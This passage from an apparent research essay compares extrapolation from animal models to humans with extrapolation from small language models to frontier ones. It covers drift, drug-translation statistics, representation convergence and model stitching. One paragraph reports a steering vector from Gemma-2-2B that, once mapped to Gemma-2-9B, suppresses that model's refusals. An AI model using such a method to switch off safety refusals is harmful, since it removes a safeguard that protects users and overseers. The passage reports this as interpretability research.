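The simulated plants may drift more easily than real ones because 12 of their 14 genes were free to take on any pattern of activity, but the networks still diverged when Van der Jagt and colleagues cut the number of free genes to six. They also looked for signs of drift in six real plant species by comparing conserved stretches of DNA near genes involved in flower development. Genes that shared some of these stretches rarely had very different patterns of activity, but some genes that shared none had very similar patterns. Drift would produce this result, but the stretches are only a rough stand-in for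 regulatory links, and the activity data covered whole organs, while the simulation tracked individual cells.

### How many solutions a circuit can have

This kind of drift requires more than one way to produce the same result. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied the pyloric network, a small group of nerve cells that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Their computer model of it had three cells, and they ran over 20 million variants. They varied the properties of the cells and the strengths of the connections between them. Widely different combinations produced "virtually indistinguishable" activity.

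*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) attributes this to such a circuit having many more adjustable properties than its output has independent features. A related modelling study, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties* (2026), used 15 parameters and compared rhythms on five measures of timing. Matching five numbers with 15 adjustable ones generally leaves about ten independent ways for circuits to differ. Among the study's closely matched circuits, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

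These results come from models, so they show that circuits could vary this much, but not that real ones do. Thomas Nowotny and Mikhail Rabinovich raised this objection to the 2004 study in *Models Wagging the Dog*, which questions both the evidence for such variety in animals and the use of large simulation databases to establish it.

Circuits with the same rhythm can also behave differently when disturbed. Injecting current into a cell can shift the timing of the rhythm in a way that reveals the strengths of hidden connections. But circuits with different parameters can share some weaknesses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tested 100 versions of the pyloric model with different parameters and similar output. The rhythm was more robust to changes in the connections than to changes in the cells' own electrical properties.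 A finding that holds across 100 versions is a better candidate for extrapolation than the parameter values of any one of them.

### What predicts conservation

Most examples of drift became famous because they surprised people, so we can't use them to estimate how common drift is. *Comparative RNAi Screens in C. elegans and C. briggsae Reveal the Impact* (Verster, Ramani and colleagues, 2014) tried to measure it more systematically by suppressing each of 1,333 matching genes in both worm species and comparing the effects. The two species look almost identical, though they separated about 20 million years ago.

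At first, 679 genes seemed to behave differently in the two species. Many of these differences probably arose because the method suppressed genes more strongly in the engineered *C. briggsae* strain. The team therefore excluded every gene with a stronger effect in that species and retested the rest with a second tool. That left 91 genes, about 7% of all those tested. The team estimates that 10–20% of these are false positives, but an automated count of offspring found differences in 57 other genes, so 7% is probably too low.

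A gene's age helped predict whether its function had changed. Fewer than 5% of the oldest genes had changed function, compared with more than 15% of those found only in this genus of worms. Genes for making proteins were under-represented among the 91, while genes for transcription factors, which control the activity of other genes, were over-represented.

The changes the team could trace were in how worms regulate and use a gene, and the team found no clear case in which the protein itself was responsible. *The Same but Different* (Haag, 2014) takes this as a sign that regulation is the main source of drift, while noting that the team had tested only six proteins for this. Suppressing the gene *bli-5*, for example, causes blisters in *C. elegans* but not in *C. briggsae*, yet the *C. briggsae* version, promoter included, fully rescues *C. elegans* mutants. The gene has kept its function,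 but changes elsewhere in the worm have altered how much depends on it. A replacement experiment like those in yeast would have shown that *bli-5* is conserved but missed this difference.

Mechanisms seem most likely to be conserved when they carry out an old, basic function, many other parts depend on them, and few alternatives would work, as with protein synthesis and the sterol pathway. They seem most likely to drift when many different arrangements give the same result, as is often true of the regulation of development. I think the number of workable alternatives matters most, because importance alone did not keep the simulated link to gene 8 or the signal that starts vulva development in the worms from changing.

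It is harder to predict how a gene with many roles will evolve. A change to such a gene is likely to do harm somewhere, which should slow its evolution. But if selection does change it, the compensating changes that follow can speed up drift. Haag lists the link between a gene's number of roles and its tendency to drift as an open question. DNA replication is among the most basic functions, yet all the human genes tested from two of its complexes failed to replace their counterparts in baker's yeast. Parts that must fit together closely can change together, so that the complex still works but its parts are no longer interchangeable with those of another species. Whether a replacement works also depends on the host, since the human replication protein PCNA fails in baker's yeast but works in fission yeast.

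The evidence for the overall pattern is also uneven. The yeast experiments tested individual parts, and only essential ones. Research on drift has mostly examined how parts regulate each other, often in systems where researchers already suspected a difference. Some of the apparent contrast between stable machinery and changeable regulation may therefore come from what researchers chose to test. The worm screen avoids much of this problem because it applied one test to many kinds of gene, but it covers only one pair of closely related species. McColgan and DiFrisco conclude that the frequency of drift is still unknown, and biologists cannot yet use the time since two species separated to predict how much hidden change to expect between them.

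## Why do treatments that work in animals so often fail in people?

Nobody knows how often mechanisms drift, but researchers have counted how often treatments that work in animals go on to help people. Developers normally test a treatment in animals first, and later trials in patients show whether the results hold in people. Most treatments fail at some stage, though the best-known failure rates measure different things.

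### From the first animal study to approval

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) draws on 122 systematic reviews that compared animal and human evidence for 367 interventions, including drugs, surgery and diets, across 54 diseases. For each intervention, the team looked for the first animal study, the first study in people, the first randomised trial (in which chance decides who gets the treatment) and any official approval. The main figures cover the 281 interventions that had at least ten years to progress after the first animal study.

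| Disease group | Interventions | Reached a human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

Approval rates differ widely between diseases, but some of them are based on very few cases. The 20% for cancer is three interventions out of 15, and the 15% for muscles and joints is two out of 13. Heart disease and stroke account for well over half of all the interventions, so their low approval rates bring down the average. Roughly one in ten of the interventions for other diseases won approval.

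The sample may make translation look better than it is, because researchers are more likely to review translation in fields where something has already translated. Despite the order the table suggests, the first animal study for 49 interventions appeared after the first human one, so the animal work can't have justified trying the treatment in people.

### What "86% concordance" measures

Ineichen and colleagues also report an 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. This figure is a ratio of two success rates, not the percentage of drugs that worked in animals and also worked in patients. A percentage that high would be very hard to reconcile with 5% approval.

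For each of 62 interventions with at least five animal studies, the team compared the share of clinical studies that were positive with the share of animal studies that were. The pooled ratio of the clinical share to the animal share was 0.86. Overall, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials.

Suppose a drug gives a positive result in four of ten animal studies and four of ten human studies. The ratio of the two success rates is 1, or "100% concordance", although the drug failed in most studies of both kinds. The ratio also leaves out every intervention that was never tested in people, and it counts a positive result from a small uncontrolled study the same as one from a large trial. Ineichen and colleagues relied on each study's own conclusion about whether the treatment had worked, and they warn that researchers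 may have presented their results too favourably.

A treatment can therefore look good in animals and in a few small human studies, then fail in a large trial or never win approval. Ineichen and colleagues think this is more likely to happen because both the animal studies and the early trials are often unreliable than because strict rules keep valuable treatments off the market. If so, the two kinds of study may agree partly because they share faults, such as a lack of proper controls.

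To know how well animals predict human results, researchers need to sort treatments into four groups: those that work in both, in neither, only in animals, or only in people. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the measured success rate depends on which groups are compared. In one older dataset on rats and dogs, animal and human results agreed 74% of the time. The animal tests identified 76% of the positive human results, but only 68% of the positive animal results were also positive in people. Across 121 publications, which used various measures, reported success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

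Few drugs meant to cure a disease are known to have failed in animals but worked in people. Developers rarely give patients a drug that did nothing for animals, so we seldom find out how many of the rejected drugs would have worked.

### Three approvals from 83 drugs

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower review of treatments for acute injuries such as burns, lung damage and spinal cord damage. It covers 1,257 studies in rats, mice and other small animals, published between 1990 and 2010. About 20% of the studies led to human trials for the same or a related use.

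The team could follow 83 drugs further. Only three (3.6%) were new kinds of drug that won approval for the use tested in the animals. Another 29 had approval for some other use, which is weak evidence about whether the animal experiments were right. Fifteen had definitively failed in trials, and most of the others were still experimental or had no route to approval.

All 83 drugs had already reached human trials, whereas the 5% from Ineichen and colleagues is counted from the first animal study, so the 3.6% and the 5% are not directly comparable. Half of the interventions in their 2024 review reached people, so about 10% of those were approved. Entwistle and colleagues also used a stricter definition of success. Their figure rises to 8.4%, fairly close to the 10%, if it includes four further approvals that they excluded, for instance because an earlier drug of the same type had come first.

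A drug could fail in people even after many encouraging animal studies. Twelve of the rodent studies tested progesterone for brain injury, and half of them led to human trials. Two large trials, with 882 and 1,195 patients, then found no benefit over a placebo. Laboratories are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones, so a long list of successes may partly reflect what they chose to publish. Enumerative induction is especially vulnerable to this bias because it relies on counting similar results.

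### What can go wrong between a rat and a stroke patient

NXY-059, a drug meant to protect the brain after a stroke, showed great promise in animals but failed in human trials. Several different faults can produce this outcome, and the failure alone does not show which was responsible.

The result may have been wrong even for the animals. If researchers choose which rats to treat, they may pick the healthier ones without meaning to, and if they know which rats got the drug, they may judge those rats' recovery more generously. Entwistle and colleagues could confirm proper randomisation in only 18% of the injury studies. They could confirm in only 34% that whoever assessed the outcome did not know which animals had been treated. Most of the remaining papers gave too little detail to tell.

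Stroke research seems to have suffered badly from this. Ineichen and colleagues describe a comparison of 37 stroke treatments that covered 209 animal studies, 75 early trials and 50 large late-stage trials. The benefit shrank at each step from animals to early trials to late ones. The reasons given in the comparison were missing randomisation and blinding, small samples, and differences in what the studies measured. If a treatment never really benefited the animals, its failure in people was not a failure of extrapolation.

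A finding can also be true of the animals studied but not of others of the same species. Stroke researchers have often used young, healthy animals, whereas the typical patient is elderly and has several other illnesses. Genetic background can matter as much. McGill and Threadgill (2023), in *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs*, describe experiments in which deleting the gene *Erbb3* from the lining of the gut reduced the number of polyps in one strain of mouse and increased it in another. The first result had encouraged companies to develop drugs that block the gene's product, but those drugs did little or nothing for patients with colon cancer. A study of one inbred strain has much the same problem as a study of one training run of a neural network.

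Treatment may also come at a different time. Ineichen and colleagues report that in cardiac arrest studies, researchers gave drugs to animals about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, but to people after about 19.4 minutes. A drug that helps only in the first ten minutes would work in the animal studies and fail in the human ones, even if the two species were identical.

The remaining explanation is that animals and people differ biologically. Children who inherit one faulty copy of the gene *RB1* often develop retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye, but mice with one faulty copy do not. McGill and Threadgill explain that a related protein protects the mice, which develop the tumour only when researchers disrupt the genes for both proteins.

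Such explanations need testing too. In people, lack of the enzyme HPRT causes Lesch–Nyhan syndrome, in which patients injure themselves. Mice without HPRT behave normally, apparently because a second enzyme, APRT, has a similar function. When researchers blocked APRT with a drug, mice without HPRT began to injure themselves, which seemed to support this explanation. But mice bred to lack both enzymes behaved normally, and nobody has fully explained why.

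Some apparent differences between species come from how the animals live. The antibody TGN1412 looked safe in mice but made six volunteers gravely ill. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* (Ehret, Torelli and colleagues, 2017) points out that laboratory mice live in such clean conditions that they lack the memory cells behind the human reaction. Animals that had been exposed to ordinary microbes, including rodents, reacted much as the volunteers did.

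Researchers could in principle tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. They would repeat the animal experiment with proper randomisation and blinding, then in old and sick animals, and then with a realistic delay before treatment. If the drug still worked, the most likely explanation for its failure in people would be a difference between the species, unless the human trial was too small or measured the wrong outcome. But once a drug has failed in patients, its developer has little reason to pay for these experiments.

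### One set of mouse data, opposite conclusions

Researchers can disagree about how alike two species are even when they have good data on both. One well-known dispute concerns severe inflammation, such as the reaction to a bad burn or a blood infection. By 2013, nearly 150 trials had tested drugs meant to block this reaction in critically ill patients, and all had failed.

In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2013), Seok, Warren and colleagues asked whether mice were part of the problem. They measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns, and four volunteers given a little endotoxin, a bacterial poison. They did the same in mice with comparable conditions. They selected 4,918 genes that had a counterpart in mice and whose activity had changed significantly in people.

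Gene activity changed in almost the same way in injured patients and burned patients. The changes in one group accounted for 91% of the variation in the changes in the other (R² = 0.91), and 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between people and mice, R² was at most 0.09, and only 47–63% of the genes changed in the same direction, when chance would give 50%. Gene activity also returned towards normal faster in mice, within hours or a few days, compared with one to six months or more in patients.

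Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, analysed the same datasets and came to the opposite conclusion. They kept only the genes that had changed significantly in both species. Among these, 77–93% changed in the same direction, and the rank correlation between the species was 0.43–0.68. The two papers' figures differ partly because Seok and colleagues reported squared correlations, but squaring 0.43 and 0.68 still gives about 0.18 and 0.46, far above 0.09.

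An invented example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose 100 genes change in patients. In mice, 20 of them change clearly, 17 in the same direction as in people. The other 80 barely change, so their measured direction matches the human one about half the time, by chance. Over all 100 genes, about 57% match (17 plus half of the 80), which is in the range that Seok and colleagues found. Over the 20 that changed clearly in mice, 85% match, which is in the range that Takao and Miyakawa found.

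Seok and colleagues asked how well mice reproduce what happens in patients, while Takao and Miyakawa asked whether the genes that respond in both species respond similarly. The second approach has a serious drawback for extrapolation, because picking out the genes that changed in both species requires the human data. Someone with only a mouse could not know which of its responses to trust, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

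In *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) used every gene measured instead of selecting some. They grouped the genes into known pathways involved in inflammation and checked which pathways had changed in each of eight human and nine mouse datasets. The changed pathways overlapped more than expected by chance in 96% of the comparisons between two human datasets, 57% of those between a human and a mouse dataset, and only 47% of those between two mouse datasets.

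The mice often differed from each other as well as from people. Mice infected with *Staphylococcus aureus*, or whose gut had been punctured so that bacteria leaked out, matched most of the human datasets about as well as those datasets matched one another. Mice that had swallowed a bacterial toxin, or had pneumonia bacteria put into their windpipes, did not match at all. Asking whether mice resemble people was therefore too coarse a question. However, Weidner and colleagues identified the best mouse models by comparing them with the human data, so someone would still have to check the choice against new patients.

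None of these analyses measured whether a drug that helps the mice also helps patients. A mouse could match people poorly on thousands of genes and still respond to a particular drug in the same way. The data also came from blood cells, although some of the damage happens elsewhere, and mouse blood has a different mix of white cells from human blood. Ehret and colleagues add that for many genes, activity measured this way does not track the amount of protein the cell makes.

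### Face, construct and predictive validity

Researchers who evaluate animal models distinguish three kinds of validity. A model has face validity if the animal's condition resembles the human one, for example in its symptoms. It has construct validity if the condition has the same causes in the animal as in people, as far as anyone understands them. It has predictive validity if treatments that do better in the model also do better in people.

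A model can have one kind of validity without the others. Mice without HPRT have the same genetic fault as patients with Lesch–Nyhan syndrome, so they have some construct validity, but they have little face validity because they don't injure themselves as patients do. Tests on the enzyme that statins block might rank several statins in the right order, even though a test tube of enzyme looks nothing like a patient with heart disease. Takao and Miyakawa showed that inflamed mice and people share part of a response, which is evidence about face validity and perhaps construct validity, while the record of failed trials is evidence about predictive validity.

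Predictive validity is the kind that matters for choosing treatments, and it is the hardest to establish. Researchers can assess the other two kinds by examining the animal model and the patients, but to measure predictive validity they need a set of treatments already tested in both.

### Why the false positives matter so much

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used a mathematical model to work out how much predictive validity matters. They wanted to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though research tools improved enormously. DNA sequencing, for instance, became more than a billion times faster.

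Their model treats drug development as a series of tests, each of which passes some candidates and rejects the others. Suppose that *A* candidates would really succeed in people and *U* would not. A test passes a fraction TPR of the good ones (its true-positive rate) and a fraction FPR of the bad ones (its false-positive rate). The survivors are then *A* × TPR good candidates and *U* × FPR bad ones, so:

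odds after the test = (*A* / *U*) × (TPR / FPR)

Suppose 10 of 100 candidate drugs would work in people. An animal test with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.4 passes 8 of those 10 and 36 of the other 90, so only 18% of the 44 drugs that pass would work. A better test with a false-positive rate of 0.1 passes the same 8 effective drugs but only 9 ineffective ones. Now 47% of the drugs that pass would work, and the company pays for 27 fewer failed trials.

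The formula also shows why a translation rate is a poor measure of how well animals predict results in people, because the rate also depends on what share of the candidates were good before testing. If only 1 candidate in 100 is good, about 7% of those that pass even the better test will be good. A field's success rate could therefore be very low because its animal tests predict poorly or because good treatments are rare, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. Some of the gap between stroke and cancer may come from a difference in how rare good treatments are.

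Adding a second test multiplies the odds again. If two mediocre tests each pass 80% of good drugs and 40% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently, 31% of the drugs that pass both are good. That is better than the 18% from one such test but still worse than the result from one good test. But similar tests tend to make similar mistakes, and a drug that wrongly passes one rodent experiment may well pass the next. Scannell and Bosley found that a second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first and only weakly with the results in people. Agreement between two animal models therefore doesn't prove that either is valid.

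### A small change in correlation

In the fuller version of the model, each candidate has one score in the animal or laboratory test and another in people. Predictive validity is the correlation between the two scores, where 1 means the test ranks the candidates perfectly and 0 means it is useless. Researchers keep the candidates that score above some threshold. The more candidates they can test, the higher they can set the threshold, so Scannell and Bosley also use it to represent throughput.

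They found that, over much of the range they explored, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the selection more than testing ten times as many candidates did. In some cases the same increase could offset a hundredfold difference in throughput.

Their equations can be applied to a case where 1% of candidates are good and the correlation is 0.4. If researchers keep the best candidate in every 1,000, about 14% of those they keep are good. Raising the correlation to 0.5 increases this to about 23%, while testing ten times as many candidates and keeping the best in every 10,000 increases it to about 21%. More testing helps slightly more than the better correlation if researchers start by keeping the best in every 100. Ten times as much testing then raises the share from about 9% to 14%, and the better correlation raises it to about 13%. More testing helps least when the correlation is close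 to zero, because researchers are then selecting strictly on a measure that has almost nothing to do with whether a candidate is good.

The result assumes that good candidates are rare and that researchers keep only a small fraction of what they test, as they do early in drug discovery but not in late trials. The main calculations also assume that both scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Scannell and Bosley often, but not always, got similar results with other distributions. The bell curve also implies that a test is as informative about exceptional candidates as about ordinary ones. A real test may fail among the exceptional ones, for instance if the highest scores come from some quirk of the animal, and stricter selection would then do harm.

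A difference of 0.1 is also very hard to detect. If researchers had tested 60 drugs in both animals and people and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.67. Few fields have 60 such drugs, and Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates of predictive validity will be educated guesses at best. Managers can easily count the compounds a laboratory tests in a week, which may be why companies have put so much effort into raising that number.

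Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug development has also become harder because of its own successes. A disease model that predicts well leads to good treatments, and researchers then have less reason to keep using it. The diseases that still lack good treatments are those whose models predict badly, and researchers keep using these models because they have nothing better. If this hypothesis is right, today's failure rates reflect the models left over after the best ones have led to treatments.

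Researchers can run experiments even faster on small neural networks than on laboratory animals, with thousands of interventions on GPT-2 small possible in an afternoon. Under Scannell and Bosley's model, this speed does little to help researchers choose what to try on a frontier model unless results in the small network correlate at least moderately with results in the frontier model.

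## What could make different networks learn the same mechanism?

Results in a small network will correlate with results in a frontier model only if something makes the two work alike. In biology that is usually common descent, which Levy and Currie treat as the normal reason to see a fly as representative of a wider class. Two language models trained from scratch have no common ancestor, because each starts from its own random weights. Any resemblance must come from how developers train them or from the problem they learn to solve.

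Biologists use the term convergent evolution for similarity without shared descent, as in the wing colours of some *Heliconius* butterflies. Such similarity is a weaker basis for extrapolation than shared descent, because different genes can produce the same result.

### Candidates for a common cause

Nearly all language models first learn to predict the next token, so a mechanism that helps with this is useful in all of them. Their training data also overlap, and even collections of English text with no pages in common contain many names, lists and repeated phrases. Most models also share an architecture, which makes some computations easy to learn, such as using an attention head to copy a name from earlier in the text.

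There may also be only a few good ways to do a task, so that training tends to find the same ones. This idea underlies the universality hypothesis, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The paper presents this as a speculative claim, to encourage research on it.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from text and others from images. Part of their argument is about counting solutions. If S₁ is the set of networks that do task 1 well, S₂ the set that do task 2 well, and so on, then a network that does all N tasks well must belong to

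S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N

Each further task can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. Models that can do more should therefore have fewer ways to differ.

The argument doesn't establish how small the set of solutions becomes. A larger model has more parameters as well as more tasks, and extra parameters usually allow more ways to do each task. As with the simulated stomach circuits of crabs, how much solutions can vary depends on how far the parameters outnumber the constraints on them, and nobody has done that count for a language model. The argument also implies that a toy model, which learns a single task, is under the least pressure to learn the same solution as other networks.

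Theorists disagree about how limited resources affect convergence. Huh and colleagues suggested that specialised models with limited energy might diverge from the shared representation. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) uses a theorem to argue that the diversity of the tasks matters most, and that an energy limit could help by removing activity the tasks don't need. The theorem applies only if the tasks together cover everything that varies in the underlying data.

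These possible causes are hard to separate. Two Pythia models have the same objective, data, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so if they learn the same mechanism, we can't tell which of these was responsible. GPT-2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share the objective of early training and probably some of the data, but how much of the architecture they share is undisclosed.

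### Do more capable models represent things more alike?

Huh and colleagues supported their hypothesis by showing that more capable language models are more similar to vision models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images, and found that part of the trend came from how researchers measure similarity.

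One popular measure, CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs in one model with the pattern in the other. It gives a positive score even for unrelated representations, and that score rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely. Large models would therefore seem to converge even if they had nothing in common.

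To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole analysis many times. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated representations would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

corrected score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

with anything below zero counted as zero. A raw score of 0.6 is worth only 0.2 if τ is 0.5. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the capability of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

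A simpler measure, the overlap between nearest neighbours, held up. For each captioned image, it counts how many of the ten images that the vision model places nearest have captions among the ten that the language model places nearest to the original caption. Chance would give an overlap of about 1%. The score's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

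You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this understates the convergence. For each model, they linked all the inputs into the tree with the shortest total length, and found that the trees of more capable models had more links in common. Agreement weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. Any such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links, so the result is less independent of the neighbour counts than their description of the tree as a global structure suggests. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still have no consensus on what the shared representation would be.

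Even if the hypothesis is right, it offers only limited support for extrapolating from small models. It predicts that models become more alike as they become more capable, so small models should be the furthest from the common solution. This supports using a large open model as a substitute for a closed frontier model more than it supports using GPT-2 small.

### Matching features one by one

Whether two models place similar inputs together is a coarse question. To compare individual features, researchers first have to separate them from the mixed responses of single neurons. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small extra network that they train on the activations of the model under study. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

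x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b

Each direction d is a candidate feature, f is how strongly that feature is active on the current token, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x accurately while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by reading the text where it is most active.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to compare a Pythia model of 160 million parameters with a similarly small Mamba model. Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running summary that it updates at every token. The two models learned from the same data with the same tokenizer, so architecture was the main difference.

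The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of both models and recorded the features' activity on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it. They repeated this with a second Pythia model trained from a different random start, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

| Pythia features matched against | Average best correlation |
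|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.681 |
| Features of a Pythia model from another random start | 0.725 |
| Features of the same Pythia model, from new SAEs | 0.806 |
| Random features | below 0.2 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.044 compared with retraining the same architecture. The SAEs account for a larger loss, since two sets trained on the same model matched at only 0.806. This is good evidence that the data and the objective can produce similar features without a shared architecture, at least in models this small. The team reports that the result also held for versions with 2.8 billion parameters.

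The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to one particular word, prefix or punctuation mark. More abstract pairs usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. A lower score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the feature, because two features can respond to the same theme but more strongly to different examples of it. Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature as belonging to only one architecture. Features relevant to safety, such as one for deception, would presumably be among the abstract ones, for which it is hardest to distinguish a real difference from a loose match using this method.

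Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether matched features also have similar relations to each other. They paired features by their activity, as Wang, Ge and colleagues did, and then compared how the feature directions were arranged. For middle layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters, the matched features scored 0.70 on a measure of how well linear transformations can line up the two arrangements, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. They scored only 0.195 on a measure based on the distances between features, though this was still far above chance. The distances also agreed less well than the rest of the structure in the vision models.

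Those scores cover only a minority of features, typically about 20% of the pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating words did not overlap, and cases where several features had the same partner. This has the same drawback as Takao and Miyakawa's selection of genes, because someone with only the smaller model could not tell which fifth of its features to trust.

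### Maps between small and large models

If two models hold the same information in differently arranged spaces, a simple transformation might convert the activations of one into those of the other. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that this is so for models with the same tokenizer and training data. The transformation they have in mind is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix and adds a constant:

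h_large ≈ A h_small + p

Researchers run the same text through both models, record the activations at one layer of each, and choose the A and p that minimize the error.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested such maps by joining two models. The first layers of one model process the text, the map converts their output, and the later layers of the other model predict the next token. The table gives the prediction loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the correct token.

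| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All the joined models could still predict text, which would be impossible if the two halves had nothing in common. But none of them did better than the smaller model alone. For Gemma, feeding the small model into the large one raised the loss by 0.92 over the large model's own, so the correct token typically got about 40% of the probability that the large model alone gave it.

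Researchers can also use the maps to transfer tools from one model to another. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as the topic of a text, from a model's activations. When Chen, Merullo and colleagues applied probes trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia to the larger one, they were nearly as accurate as probes trained on the larger model itself. The team also transferred steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour. Vectors meant to make Gemma answer in another language worked well for some languages and badly for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

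Bello and colleagues also tested a vector more relevant to safety. They took the difference between Gemma-2-2B's average activations on 128 harmless prompts and on 128 harmful ones, which gives a direction that can switch off the model's refusals. After mapping, this vector suppressed refusals in the 9B model about as well as one computed there directly. This was a small test of one behaviour, with only 15 responses at each steering strength, all judged by GPT-4.1.

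Chen, Merullo and colleagues sorted the features of GPT-2 small to see which ones transfer badly. They had a language model rewrite sentences so that the structure stayed the same but the meaning changed, as when "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" becomes "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active on all the versions and semantic if it was active on only some. A feature that is active on the last comma of a list, for example, is structural. Structural features transferred fairly consistently to GPT-2 medium, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This may be because larger models use much of their extra space for increasingly specific meanings.

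A difference in width also limits how much of a larger model can be mapped from a smaller one, and more training cannot remove this limit. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584. An affine map from the smaller to the larger can cover at most 2,304 of those dimensions, so there are at least 1,280 it cannot cover. If the larger model has a feature that the smaller one lacks, mapping the smaller model's features will not reveal it.

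### What a linear map leaves open

A good linear map between two models' representations shows that the models hold similar information in a similar form at the chosen layers, but not that they computed it in the same way. For example, one network might determine whether a number is even from its last digit, and another by dividing it by two. A linear map could convert one network's representation of the result into the other's perfectly, yet an edit that disabled the first network's method might have no effect on the second.

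In the Gemma results, mapping activations from one model to another preserved information that the second model could not use well. When Chen, Merullo and colleagues mapped the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's space and straight back, the 2B model's loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.53. The mapped activations had kept almost all the information, as the training of the maps encouraged, yet the 9B model's later layers predicted poorly from them.

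Another feature in GPT-2 small made a later head pay more attention to the first token, which in effect switches the head off. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still did this to one head but also gained the opposite role of switching attention on, which the team calls somewhat mysterious.

Successful steering is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the direction can change the larger model's behaviour, though not that the model normally uses it. Networks can also perform the same computation with different components. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that Mamba and Pythia continue a repeated phrase by the same basic method, but Mamba uses other components to do what Pythia does with attention heads.

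Fitting a map also requires the larger model's activations. Outside researchers can't get these for Claude Fable 5.2, and anyone who could get them could compute the steering vector directly in that model. This is the extrapolator's circle again. A map that can be fitted on ordinary text alone could still save work, though, when there are many probes or vectors to transfer.

### Across model families

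Almost all the evidence from maps comes from models in the same family. Gemma-2-9B is only about four and a half times the size of Gemma-2-2B, and Bello and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model of 100 million parameters could steer one of 70 billion. Models from different developers also tend to split text into different tokens, which makes their activations hard to line up. Bello and colleagues mention that another group, working at the same time, got mixed or negative results with affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear one.

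Informal tests on models of one to three billion parameters support the same conclusion. Similarity between families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen was above chance but much weaker than within a family. Linear maps between models preserved broad topic distinctions better than fine detail. These models are small, so the tests don't rule out closer agreement between larger ones.

Longer training may make different networks more likely to learn the same mechanism. Smith, Reddy and Schwab, in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, trained several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the data or the subset of data used. The versions' predictions differed but became more similar as training went on. Networks can make similar predictions through different mechanisms, though, so this doesn't show that the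 versions' mechanisms also became more similar.

### Models that do have ancestors

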